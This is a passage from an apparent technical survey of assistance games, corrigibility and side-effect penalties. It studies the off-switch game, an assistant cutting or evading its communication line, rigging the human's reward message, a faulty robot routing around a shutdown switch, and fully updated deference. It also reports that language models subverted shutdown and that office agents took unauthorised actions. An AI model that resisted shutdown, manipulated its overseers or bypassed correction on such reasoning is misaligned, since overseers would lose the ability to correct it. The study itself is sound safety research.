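The general theorem is that the anticipating human and the robot that expects such a human form a best joint policy if the human's best actions are different for every goal and none of them earns less than the team could get if the robot had known the goal from the start. Checking these two conditions takes time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. The theorem holds in the limit where the human makes no errors. For goals that the robot initially thinks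 unlikely, the calculated benefit of signalling can be tiny, and the human must be correspondingly precise.

The two-goal example falls outside this class. If sending a message reduces the reward, only silence avoids the loss, and silence cannot stand for both goals. The procedure fails even without this penalty, because a human acting alone has no use for messages, so every message is equally good under either goal. The simulated robot therefore learns nothing from them, and the anticipating human has no reason to prefer one to another. The procedure can build a code from actions with different practical effects, but not from messages that have no meaning yet.

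### Learning an equilibrium through practice

Players who cannot agree on a code beforehand may be able to develop one. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (ICML 2026) consider a human and an assistant who play T separate rounds. In each round, the human sees a preference θ, which may differ from the last one, and acts. The assistant sees the action and responds. Unlike in the delayed game, it then sees the reward.

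Their measure of success is assistance regret:

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − (total reward the players actually got)

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues set α to 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If this regret grows more slowly than T, the average reward per round is eventually at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair would have earned. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

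The 63% guarantee comes from a structure much like Kreps's menus. An assistant policy assigns one response to each human action, so it offers the human a menu of action–response pairs. The human picks the best pair for the current θ, and the menu's value is the reward of that pair. A new pair adds less value the more pairs the menu already contains, and efficient methods for maximising functions with diminishing returns of this kind can guarantee 63% of the maximum.

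To coordinate, the human computes a good pair of policies from past preferences, plays the human's policy in that pair, and rarely switches to another pair. The assistant runs a separate learning algorithm for each human action and adapts after a switch. Regret over T rounds then grows roughly as T^(3/4). If the players start with a shared codebook that translates sequences of human actions into assistant policies, regret grows only as the square root of T, because the human can tell the assistant its new policy instead of leaving the assistant to discover it. Over 10,000 rounds, the regret per round would be about 0.1 without the codebook and 0.01 with it, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

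These guarantees require the human to follow the prescribed algorithm, which real people may not do. They also require the sequence of preferences to be fixed before play. If preferences can respond to earlier rounds, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on what the players can learn. Only what the players have learned carries over from one round to the next, so a wrong guess loses one round's reward, whereas an assistant that leaves the hub for the wrong room loses all later reward. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave long interactions under a single fixed preference, the situation in the delayed game, as an open problem.

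## Revelations that the assistant can influence, and ones that are partial or mistaken

In the games described so far, the assistant can prepare for the human's message but cannot affect it. Nothing in the game can change when the message arrives, and the message is true, complete and final. A real machine might be able to hurry its designers, cut them off or lead them to a convenient answer, and the designers might leave something out or get it wrong.

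### An assistant that can hasten or block the message

Suppose the assistant in the two-goal example can cut its line of communication to the human, with no penalty or other effect. An argument that I. J. Good published in 1967 implies that it has nothing to gain by doing so. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Frank Ramsey had anticipated the argument in an unpublished note, as had Janina Hosiasson in a 1931 article.

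Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, sets out Good's theorem by comparing two amounts. An agent that chooses a plan f now can expect

max over f of E[f]

An agent that first learns which of several possible pieces of evidence e is true, and only then chooses, can expect

Σ P(e) · max over f of E[f | e]

The second amount is never smaller than the first. Whatever e turns out to be, the agent can still pick the plan it would have picked without it. If it always did so, the two amounts would be equal. It switches only when another plan is better given e. In the hub, choosing now is worth 5.4, and choosing after hearing from the human at step 0 is worth 9.

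The assistant may have to forgo reward to wait for a later message, but it doesn't have to wait. Cutting the line cannot raise its expected reward, because with the line intact it can ignore the message and follow any plan it could follow with the line cut. With a geometric revelation time, keeping the line raises expected reward by 0.39 if p is 0.2 and by 1.96 if p is 0.5. For the same reason, the assistant has an incentive to hurry the human. If p is 0.2 and a phone call would bring the answer at step 1, the call raises the value of the best plan from 5.79 to 8.10, so the assistant should make it even if calling reduces its reward by 2.3.

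Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and a real machine might not meet these conditions. Neth describes decision theories that give extra weight to the worst outcomes, under which an agent may turn down free evidence because it might be misleading. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem also does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, at least under the more plausible theories of how such agents should choose. Exact Bayesian updating is also NP-hard, so a machine facing a large problem could probably only approximate it. Neth argues that an advanced machine would know this about itself, and that for any probability of a faulty update, however small, there is some situation in which it should refuse free evidence. This last difficulty hardly arises in the delayed game, where the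 assistant updates only once, from the prior to certainty.

The theorem also doesn't cover blocking the message as a by-product of something useful. If the assistant could use the copper in the line for a repair worth 0.5 to the human under either reward function, it should cut the line when p is 0.2 and keep it when p is 0.5. Once it is inside room A, where the message is of no use, it should cut the line for any gain. If the prior is right, the human loses nothing on average from these choices. If the prior is overconfident, the assistant will cut the line for gains too small to justify losing the message.

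The assistant may also move out of the human's reach, a risk that Turner and colleagues raise themselves. To include it in the model, let the probability of hearing the message depend on the state, so that the Bellman equation for the waiting period becomes

W(s) = R̄(s) + γ · max over a of E[p(s′) · V*_D(s′) + (1 − p(s′)) · W(s′)]

Suppose p is 0.2 in the hub, and a one-way door leads from there to a yard. The yard gives a reward of 0.1 per step under both reward functions, and both rooms are one step away from it, but the human's voice reaches the yard with a probability of only 0.05 per step. An assistant that knows this should stay in the hub, which has a value of 5.79. An assistant that assumes p is 0.2 everywhere calculates a value of 6.11 for moving to the yard. It moves there, waits longer for the message, and gets only 3.41.

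An assistant with the correct model won't necessarily stay within reach. If the yard gave a reward of 0.5 per step, leaving would be worth 5.90 and the assistant should leave. If p depends only on the current state, the designer can still use the earlier method and solve an ordinary MDP, although its effective discount rate now varies from state to state. The value can also still be split into average reward and POWER, but the assistant can now influence when the POWER term counts.

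### Steering what the human says

An assistant that can influence the content of the message may have a stronger motive to interfere, depending on what it maximises. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn a reward function while maximising it. Their learning process ρ assigns a probability distribution over reward functions, P(R | h, ρ), to every complete history h of actions and observations. They define two properties such a process should have.

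A learning process is uninfluenceable if it only gathers evidence about facts that the agent cannot change. Let an environment μ be a full description of how the world responds to the agent, including what people would answer if it asked them. The process is uninfluenceable if some rule η assigns probabilities to reward functions given the environment alone, such that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h)

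where the sum runs over environments. The history then matters only as evidence about μ.

A process is unriggable if the agent's policy does not affect the reward function it should expect to end up with, averaged over everything that may happen. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The reverse is not always true, though Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has the same expected reward function as some uninfluenceable one over a large enough set of environments.

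In one example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 under the banker reward function, and becoming a doctor earns 1 under the doctor reward function. Whether the child can manipulate the process depends on what the parents would say.

| What the parents would say | The process is | Effect of choosing a parent |
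|---|---|---|
| Both the same, with either career equally likely | Uninfluenceable | None |
| Each banker or doctor, independently and with equal probability | Unriggable but influenceable | May change the answer, but not the odds |
| The mother banker, the father doctor, for certain | Riggable | Decides the career |

In the riggable case the child asks the mother. It would do so even if asking her reduced the reward by 1 under both reward functions, since 10 − 1 is still more than the 1 from asking the father. The child then does worse than it could have under both the banker's reward function (9 instead of 10) and the doctor's (0 instead of 1). Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an agent maximising the value of an unriggable process never does this, and that for every riggable process some relabelling of the reward functions makes the agent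 do it.

Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, the agent can swap the reward functions for white and black, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Both functions remain equally likely, but swapping raises the agent's expected reward, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

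Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a version of the career problem in a small grid world, where each step reduced the reward by 0.1. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided them. Until it asked, its reward function was an even mixture of the banker's and the doctor's, so it took the banker's money for a nominal reward of 4.9, although its reward under the doctor's function was −0.1. When the mother would say "banker", the agent went to ask her even though it could already predict her answer, and got 9.5 instead of the 9.9 it would have got by going straight to the money.

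Changing one reward in the two-goal example creates such a motive. Suppose room B gives a reward of 2 per step if B is the true goal, while room A still gives 1 if A is the true goal, and the assistant can get the human to announce B whichever goal is true.

| What the assistant does | Reward per step as announced | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the human answer honestly and obeys | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 | 1.4 |
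| Gets the human to announce B and obeys | 2 | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 |

An assistant that maximises whatever reward function the human announces will steer the human, but one that maximises the true reward will not. If it did, it would hear "B" under either goal, so the message would carry no evidence and the assistant would get only the 0.8 that it could get by going to B without asking. Steering would therefore lose it 0.6 per step, so Good's argument covers the content of the message as well as its timing.

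Shah replied to Armstrong that an optimal assistant in an assistance game has no reason to rig the learning process relative to its own prior, because the game posits a true reward function that exists before play starts and that the assistant cannot alter. Armstrong answered that a design can look like a prior with an update rule and still be riggable. For example, a machine might start with equal probabilities for "make cake" and "cause death", and update on what its programmer says. If the programmer's words define the goal instead of giving evidence about it, the machine gains by getting the programmer to name whichever goal is easier. A fixed reward function can also depend on what people say. Patients may value an operation only if they consent to it, and a machine that maximises such a reward function has an incentive to talk them into consenting.

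The delayed game excludes both cases by definition, because θ is fixed at the start, rewards depend only on the state of the world, and messages don't affect that state. Shah agreed that a bad prior or update rule would cause trouble. The two seem to agree about the mathematics but still disagree about whether designers could specify a θ that is really beyond the machine's influence.

Armstrong and colleagues propose a fix that works for any learning process. If designers tell a machine to maximise the reward that someone will write on a note in an hour, the machine can write the note itself. If they tell it to maximise the reward that someone would have written had the machine never been turned on, it gains nothing by forging the note. This makes the process uninfluenceable, but the designers have to define the hypothetical situation rigorously in advance. Armstrong and colleagues also concede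 that a process that people can modify while the machine is running is almost certainly riggable, which is a problem for designers who hope to correct their machine later.

### A wrong prior

A wrong prior can do harm even if nobody interferes with the message. For example, an assistant that gives A a probability of 0.95 never waits, because the limit for waiting is 0.9 even if the announcement comes at step 1.

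Suppose the right probability of A is 0.6 and the human is about to speak at step 1. The assistant expects 8.55 from going to A and 8.10 from waiting, so it goes to A, but on average it gets only 5.40. In 40% of cases it hears "B" when it is already in room A and it is too late to act on it.

Smaller errors change the plan only when the two plans are nearly equal in value. At p = 0.2, raising q from 0.6 to 0.65 makes the assistant choose A, which loses 0.39 in value. Underconfidence can lose as much value as overconfidence. If A's true probability is 0.95 but the assistant believes it is 0.5, then at p = 0.2 the assistant waits and gets a value of 5.79 instead of 8.55.

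### The off-switch game

A similar problem affects the best-known argument that uncertainty about the goal makes a machine accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can take an action worth U to a human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. A rational human switches the robot off exactly when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting or switching off at once, and it is better if U could be either positive or negative.

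Neth repeats an example by Stuart Russell in which a machine called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

The result weakens if the human makes mistakes. For a normally distributed belief with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

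Δ = σ² · E[slope] − |μ| · P(correction)

The slope measures how much more likely the human is to permit the action when it is slightly better. A correction is a human decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The robot is more willing to wait when it is uncertain about U, and less willing when it has a strong opinion and the human often corrects it arbitrarily. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery should not offer the toddler an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

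Even a very small error rate can make it better for Rob to act without asking Alice. In Neth's variant, Rob believes that the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to her. Booking without asking is worth 40, and obeying a reliable answer is worth 40.5. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, whether because of a noisy line, a lie or self-deception, obeying it is worth 40.5 − 41ε. Rob should then book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. Good's theorem still holds, because learning an answer doesn't require obeying it. Above that error rate, Rob loses nothing by listening to Alice but would book whatever she said.

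The off-switch game also assumes that waiting doesn't reduce the reward. In the hub, an assistant with a probability of 0.95 for A would wait for an announcement that was certain to come at step 1 if the discount rate were above 0.95. So the assistant goes to the wrong room only when its prior is overconfident and waiting also reduces the reward.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops a further assumption, that the human knows everything the assistant knows. In one example, a human wants to delete some files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has the following values, and not running it is worth 0.

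| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average of 1. Under the best pair of policies, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, for an average of 1.75. The assistant should therefore sometimes bypass the human, even though the human is perfectly rational and the two share every goal.

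Giving the human more information can make the assistant ask less. In a variant with three versions and two types of code, the assistant should always ask if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If the human sees the full number, the assistant should ask about one type and run the other without asking, which raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3. Garber and colleagues extend Good's result to two players by proving that extra information never lowers the value of the best joint policy. But if the human ignores what the assistant's behaviour reveals, better information for the human can lower the value, so the assistant may have reason to withhold it.

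They also prove that if one player can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can make all the decisions. The delayed game is a case of this, because the human passes on the whole reward function and the assistant never needs to ask from then on. A machine with private information could safely use such a message too, because learning what the human wants does not stop it from applying what it knows, whereas an order might.

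### Errors in the machine and full updating

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers how a programming error by the designers affects the argument for deference. ("CIRL" is short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.) A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that the robot's copy of the reward function has the wrong sign, 2 + 52θ. The risky action then looks better than the safe one for either value of θ, so nothing the human says about θ can change the robot's choice. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50, which is enough to make the expected value of the whole game negative for the human.

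Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, since the faulty robot still expects at least 2 from carrying on. If the designers program the robot to shut down on command whatever it believes, the human can order the safe action first and then a shutdown if the robot disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. But if there is a route around the place where the switch works, the faulty robot takes it. Carey also tries rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward makes even a sound robot shut down when there is no need to. A reward equal to what the robot expects to lose by shutting down works if the robot loses a little by taking the detour, but fails if it gains a little, for example because it can use the parts of the switch for something else.

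Turner and colleagues' assistant has something like Carey's hard-coded command, since an assistant built to follow Lemma 2.3 obeys the announced reward function whatever its prior was. It also has the same weakness, because an assistant with an overconfident prior bypasses the human's message by entering Room A before the human has spoken.

One reply, in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, is that any method can fail if implemented wrongly, although some are more fragile than others. Carey answers that people need an off switch precisely when everything else has failed, so it should not depend on an error-free prior and reward function. Carey recommends a small, simple module with code that people could verify, in a machine that has no incentive to remove it.

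Some recent work puts obedience into the objective instead of deriving it from uncertainty. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks five separate objectives, including deference and keeping the switch accessible, so strictly that no amount of task reward can outweigh the objectives ranked above it. Nayebi proves that this gives exact corrigibility in a single round of the partially observable off-switch game. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, also give the shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task. They cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models, including GPT-5, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system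 prompt, which should take precedence over other instructions.

The objection of fully updated deference, which *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, applies even to a machine without bugs. The machine defers because it can learn about the reward function from the human's decisions. Once it has learned everything it can, those decisions add no information, and it acts on its own estimate. A machine that foresees this may avoid being switched off now so that it can finish learning and then act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information may disable the switch, consult those sources and decide for itself.

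Russell's hotel example shows how large this incentive can be. Suppose Alice's answers are wrong 5% of the time, while Rob could learn exactly what the hotel is worth to her by reading her diary. Obeying her answer is worth 0.95 × 18 − 0.05 × 8 = 16.7. Ignoring it and reading the diary is worth 18.

Defenders of assistance games reply that Alice gains the extra 1.3 too. If the prior is right, a machine that has finished learning overrules people only when they are mistaken about what they want, and a machine with a long future has good reason to learn thoroughly before doing anything drastic. The objection then applies only to wrong priors. If the prior assigns zero probability to the true reward function, more evidence will only make the machine confident in some other function. Critics accept this and say it is their point, because they wanted uncertainty about the goal to protect people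 when designers get the prior wrong. The critics seem right about this. Uncertainty helps a machine with a good prior use corrections well, but it doesn't replace a switch that works regardless of the prior.

In the delayed game, the assistant updates fully in one step, when the reward is revealed. Nothing the human says afterward has any effect, so a mistake in the revelation is permanent.

### Messages that are mistaken or incomplete

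Suppose the human has a 10% chance of naming the wrong room. An assistant in the hub that follows the message can then expect a reward of 8.1 instead of 9 when the human speaks. It should accept an average wait of up to 4.5 steps, compared with 6 for a reliable message.

The theorems need only one change. In place of the average optimal value, the designer uses the value of doing as well as possible after an imperfect message m:

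V_M(s) = Σ P(m) · max over π of E[V^π_R(s) | m]

This is 8.1 in the hub and still 6 in room A and 4 in room B. By Good's theorem, V_M lies between the value of acting on the prior alone and the average optimal value. The split into two terms and the reward function R′ still hold with V_M in this role if the message is the last one and its errors do not depend on the assistant's actions. If further messages may follow, the belief can change more than once and the problem is again a general POMDP.

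Lemma 2.3 no longer holds when the message can be wrong. The assistant should now weigh the message against its prior, and in this example it should ignore the announcement "B" whenever the error rate is higher than its prior probability for B. With an error rate of 10%, an assistant that started with a probability of 0.95 for A assigns B only 0.32 after hearing "B", and goes to A. An unreliable message may therefore fail to correct a wrong prior, even if it arrives early enough for a reliable one to do so.

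A message can also be true but ambiguous, like the block at the side that left the robot with a belief of only 1/3 in the side shape. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* treats this as a case of a general ceiling on what such a robot can infer. Suppose an action is one of k equally good actions under the true goal and one of m under the other, and the robot's prior probability for the true goal is b. A human who makes no errors and picks among the best actions at random leaves the robot with a belief of

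(b/k) / (b/k + (1 − b)/m)

More care on the human's part cannot raise this figure. If k = m, the action teaches the robot nothing.

An incomplete message is most dangerous when the assistant takes it for a complete one. Suppose the human announces the rewards for the rooms but forgets to mention a vase, and breaking the vase would save the assistant one step on the way to the right room, a gain of 9 − 8.1 = 0.9. Suppose also that, under the assistant's prior, there is a probability of one half that breaking the vase lowers the human's reward by 5. If the assistant keeps its prior for whatever the human left out, it expects to lose 2.5 by breaking the vase, so it walks around it. If it assumes that anything left out has a reward of zero, it breaks the vase to gain the 0.9.

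Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, generalises this danger. If a robot's model omits properties of the world that the person cares about, the robot keeps taking suboptimal actions with positive probability, however long it learns. Under fairly general conditions, optimising any fixed but incomplete description of someone's preferences eventually causes arbitrarily large losses, because the robot takes resources away from whatever the description omits. One remedy in the dissertation is to keep revising the objective, which a single final message rules out. Hadfield-Menell also finds that communication can do unlimited harm if the robot misreads the human's code. In the hub, an assistant that takes "A" to mean B and "B" to mean A gets 0, but it could have got 5.4 by ignoring the message.

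### Tastes that change and preferences that no number captures

The human's tastes may change while the assistant waits. Suppose that at each step the goal has a 0.1 probability of being redrawn from the prior, and that the current goal determines the reward. Before the revelation this makes no difference, since the average reward is still 0.6 in room A and 0.4 in room B at every step. But what the human says will gradually go out of date. For an assistant in the hub, the value of hearing the message falls from 9 to 6.73, and the longest average wait it should accept falls from 6 steps to 2.2. If the probability of a redraw is above 1/3, the assistant should go to A even if the human has just said "B". The two theorems still hold with the new value in place of the average optimal value, as long as the assistant's actions don't affect the changes.

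If the assistant can change the human's tastes, the designer has to decide which tastes count. Neth notes that just proposing the hotel might change what Alice wants, and that a machine could have an incentive to make her easier to satisfy. People usually don't mind a friend talking them into trying strawberries, but they would object to a machine getting them addicted to heroin, even though both can leave them wanting more. An assistance game with a single fixed θ can't represent this difference. Shah has said that assistance games don't come close to solving the problem of people who acquire new preferences.

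Some preferences may not correspond to any reward function. A person may be unable to rank a quiet life in room A against good company in room B, and yet not think them equally good. One can represent such a person by a set of reward functions, and say that they prefer one plan to another only if no function in the set ranks the first lower and at least one ranks it higher. The assistant can then rule out some plans, such as staying in the hub forever, which offers less quiet than going to A and no more company. But it can't choose between A and B by maximising expected reward, because the expected reward is no longer a single number. The theorems hold only for each reward function in the set separately.

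An assistant that mistakes this condition for ordinary uncertainty may wait in the hub for an announcement that the human cannot make. Pressing the human for an answer also causes a problem. Benavoli and colleagues prove that someone who must choose between options they cannot compare will look irrational to the robot, because they may choose differently when the same pair comes up again. As in the off-switch game, a robot that treats the human as irrational has less reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues point out that people who rate pairs of answers from language models usually must pick one, with no way to say that the two are incomparable.

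## Penalties for side effects as approximate solutions

The assistant in the previous section breaks a vase because the human's message doesn't mention it. Designers can make the same omission when they first write a reward function. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, divide a reward function into a part about the task and a part about the rest of the environment. The task part is fairly easy to write, because the designer built the machine for that task. The other part has to cover everything else the machine might disturb, and whatever the designer forgets has a reward of zero. A robot rewarded for crossing a room may therefore break furniture on the way or, in an example from Turner's dissertation, kick a credit card under a fridge. A more skilled machine would still cause these side effects, since Lindner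 and colleagues count only effects that would remain under an optimal policy for the machine's reward function.

Recent AI agents also sometimes do more than users ask. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the model took an action that the user had not authorised, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings instead of one. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the rate was 12.8%. Many of these cases involved ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question first. Without the ambiguous tasks, the rate for successful runs falls to 4.1%. The test counts unauthorised actions whether or not they do harm.

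No one can list everything a machine should leave alone, so some researchers have tried to limit its overall effect on the world instead. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) names two challenges for this approach: defining impact, and allowing enough of it for the machine to be useful. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, write that the definition needs a baseline, a measure of how far the world has moved from it, and a model that predicts what the machine's actions will do.

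The delayed game suggests a way to measure side effects. Turner and colleagues propose defining a negative side effect as a reduction in the value the agent could attain under the true reward function, which it doesn't know yet. In the two-goal example, going to room A lowers this value from 9 to 0 if the human wants B. If the human wants A, the value rises from 9 to 10, so there is no negative side effect. The average loss over the prior is 0.4 × 9 − 0.6 × 1 = 3, which is the difference between the average optimal values of the hub and room A.

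### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, had already built a penalty on a similar idea, three years before the delayed game. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals. The 2022 version of the formula is

R_AUP(s, a) = R_env(s, a) − (λ/N) · Σ |Q*ᵢ(s, a) − Q*ᵢ(s, ∅)|

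- R_env is the reward function that the designer wrote for the task, which may be wrong.
- The sum runs over N auxiliary reward functions, which stand in for goals the designer might later turn out to have.
- Q*ᵢ(s, a) is the value under auxiliary function i of taking action a in state s and then acting optimally for that function.
- ∅ is the action of doing nothing, so each term compares acting now with doing nothing now.
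- λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the two-goal example has two auxiliary functions, the first giving a reward of 1 per step in room A and the second giving the same in room B. If the assistant does nothing in the hub for a step, it can still get 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 under either function. If it goes to A, it can get 9 under the first and 0 under the second. These values differ from 8.1 by 0.9 and 8.1, which average to 4.5, so the penalty is 4.5λ. If the designer uses the average reward function as R_env, going to A yields 5.4 before the penalty. The assistant therefore goes to A if λ is below 1.2 and stays in the hub forever if it is above 1.2. If doors led back from the rooms to the hub, the penalty would be only about 0.86λ, because the assistant could easily undo the move.

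The auxiliary functions don't have to resemble anything the designer wants. In the 2019 experiments, the functions assigned each state a random reward between 0 and 1, and five were enough to prevent side effects in one of the test worlds. Turner and colleagues explain this by a correlation between goals. Breaking expensive equipment makes it harder to achieve almost any goal that involves the equipment, so the damage is likely to reduce the agent's ability to achieve a random goal to some extent.

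Because the formula takes an absolute value, AUP penalises gains as well as losses. Nobody minds if an agent becomes better able to do what they want, but the designers must also remain able to correct the agent. An agent that hides to avoid shutdown can pursue almost any goal better than one that its designers have switched off, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding.

### The game's solution as a penalty

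Turner and colleagues show in Proposition 3.3 that the solution of the delayed game can take a similar form. Suppose the revelation time is geometric, with probability p at each step. Choose any baseline policy, and let s°ᵢ be the state it would have reached by step i. An optimal prefix policy then maximises

R_M(sᵢ) = R̄(sᵢ) − (p/(1 − p)) · (E[V*_D(s°ᵢ)] − V*_D(sᵢ))

at the discount rate (1 − p)γ. This is the average reward minus a penalty for the loss of average optimal value relative to the baseline. The proof starts from the reward function R′ of Theorem 2.9 and takes two steps.

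1. Subtract p · E[V*_D(s°ᵢ)] from R′ at each step i. The assistant's choices don't affect where the baseline policy would have led, so this takes the same total away from every prefix policy.
2. Divide by 1 − p, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

The baseline term is therefore a constant and cannot change behaviour. To see this in the two-goal example, let p be 1/6, so the weight p/(1 − p) is 0.2. From step 1 onwards, the values of R_M are as follows.

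| Assistant's state | If the baseline is to stay in the hub | If the baseline is to go to B at once |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0 | 1 |
| Room A | 0 | 1 |
| Room B | −0.6 | 0.4 |

Changing the baseline adds 1 to every row, so the hub and room A remain tied, as they should at this value of p. Even a baseline policy of smashing everything within reach would give the right answer, because the "penalty" is a bonus for average optimal value minus a constant set by the baseline.

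The proposition gives the weight a definite meaning. The weight is 1/19 if p is 0.05, 1 if p is 0.5 and 9 if p is 0.9, so the assistant should be more careful about its options when a correction is likely soon. In 2019, Turner and colleagues loosely interpreted λ as the designer's belief about how wrong the stated reward might be. In the game, that belief belongs in the prior, and the weight depends only on p.

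AUP differs from this solution in several ways.

| | Solution of the game | AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the task | Average reward function | Reward function the designer wrote |
| Other goals | Reward functions in the prior, weighted by probability | Auxiliary functions, weighted equally |
| Comparison | With a fixed baseline policy, which makes no difference | With doing nothing from the current state, which does |
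| Gain in attainable value | Counts in favour of an action | Counts against it |
| Discount rate | (1 − p)γ | γ |

These differences can change which action is best. Suppose the door to room B will jam unless the assistant props it open now, and p is 0.5. In the game, the assistant should prop it open and wait in the hub, which is worth 7.36, because going to A is worth only 5.40. Under AUP, doing nothing lets the door jam, so propping it open counts as a change, and the penalty is 4.05λ with the same two auxiliary functions as before. Similarly, if the assistant is one step outside the hub, the solution of the game rewards it for going in, but AUP penalises it for doing so.

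AUP also takes the absolute value of each change before averaging, so if an action makes one goal easier and another harder by the same amount, AUP penalizes both changes. In the game, the two changes cancel out if the goals are equally likely.

Turner and colleagues say only that the two formulas look somewhat similar. They acknowledge that they have not derived AUP, or any other existing method, as a solution of the game, and they hope that others will find conditions under which AUP solves it. They call the choice of baseline "more of an art than a science". They think such methods produce reasonable prefix policies without depending much on the prior, which would help a designer who can't write one down, but they have not proved this either.

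### The gridworld test

There is no proof of the connection. The evidence for it comes from an experiment in two gridworlds, small worlds made of squares, which other researchers had designed to test for side effects. In Options, a crate blocks the agent's way to a goal square, and pushing the crate down traps it permanently in a corner. In Damage, a person paces between the agent and the goal, and the agent can bump into them.

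The agent can move in four directions or do nothing, and an episode lasts 20 steps. Turner and colleagues compared a plain agent, which follows an optimal policy for reaching the goal square, with an AUP agent that has 20 random auxiliary functions. Both use a discount rate of 0.996. The designers correct the agent at step 10, and its score under a reward function R is

E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + … + γ⁹R(s₉) + γ¹⁰V*_R(s₁₀)]

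This is the expected reward in the delayed game when the reward is certain to be revealed at step 10. Turner and colleagues scored the agents on reward functions that neither agent had seen: 1,000 random functions, an "intended" function that gives 1 for being at the goal and −2 for causing the side effect, and its inverse, which rewards the side effect. The table shows the AUP agent's score minus the plain agent's.

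| Reward function | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Random: cases in which AUP scored higher | 780 of 1,000 | 493 of 1,000 |
| Random: mean difference | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Random: median difference | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Intended | 472 | 495 |
| Inverse of intended | −2 | −20 |

The differences on the intended function look very large for a 20-step episode because V*_R counts rewards far beyond the end of the episode. At this discount rate, a reward of 1 per step forever is worth 250, so a penalty of 2 per step for a wedged crate comes to about 500. With a discount rate of 0.9, it would come to 20. We can therefore infer little about the AUP agent's skill from the size of its advantage, except that it avoided the side effect and the plain agent did not.

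If the inverse function is the right one and the designers want the crate in the corner, the AUP agent can still push it there after step 10 and loses only a little from the delay. The plain agent can't get the crate out of the corner again. In Options, the AUP agent has the higher expected score unless the inverse function is more than 99.6% likely relative to the intended one. In Damage, the threshold is about 96%. The same asymmetry makes waiting in the hub worthwhile, although here the agent gives up much less by waiting.

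On random reward functions, AUP has a clear advantage in Options and almost none in Damage. Turner and colleagues say they don't know why. It may be because an agent that has not bumped into the person can still do so later. Under many random functions, both agents may end up in the same states, with scores that differ only by the reward they collected in the first ten steps. The median advantage would then be near zero, with a few large advantages for AUP when the reward function favours states where the person is still there, which would fit the long right tail that Turner and colleagues report.

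The random functions are a weaker test than one might expect from their number, because they come from the same distribution as AUP's auxiliary functions. The average reward under this distribution is the same in every state, so on average only the agent's position at step 10 matters. AUP is designed to do something close to preserving value under such functions, so the result in Damage is rather disappointing.

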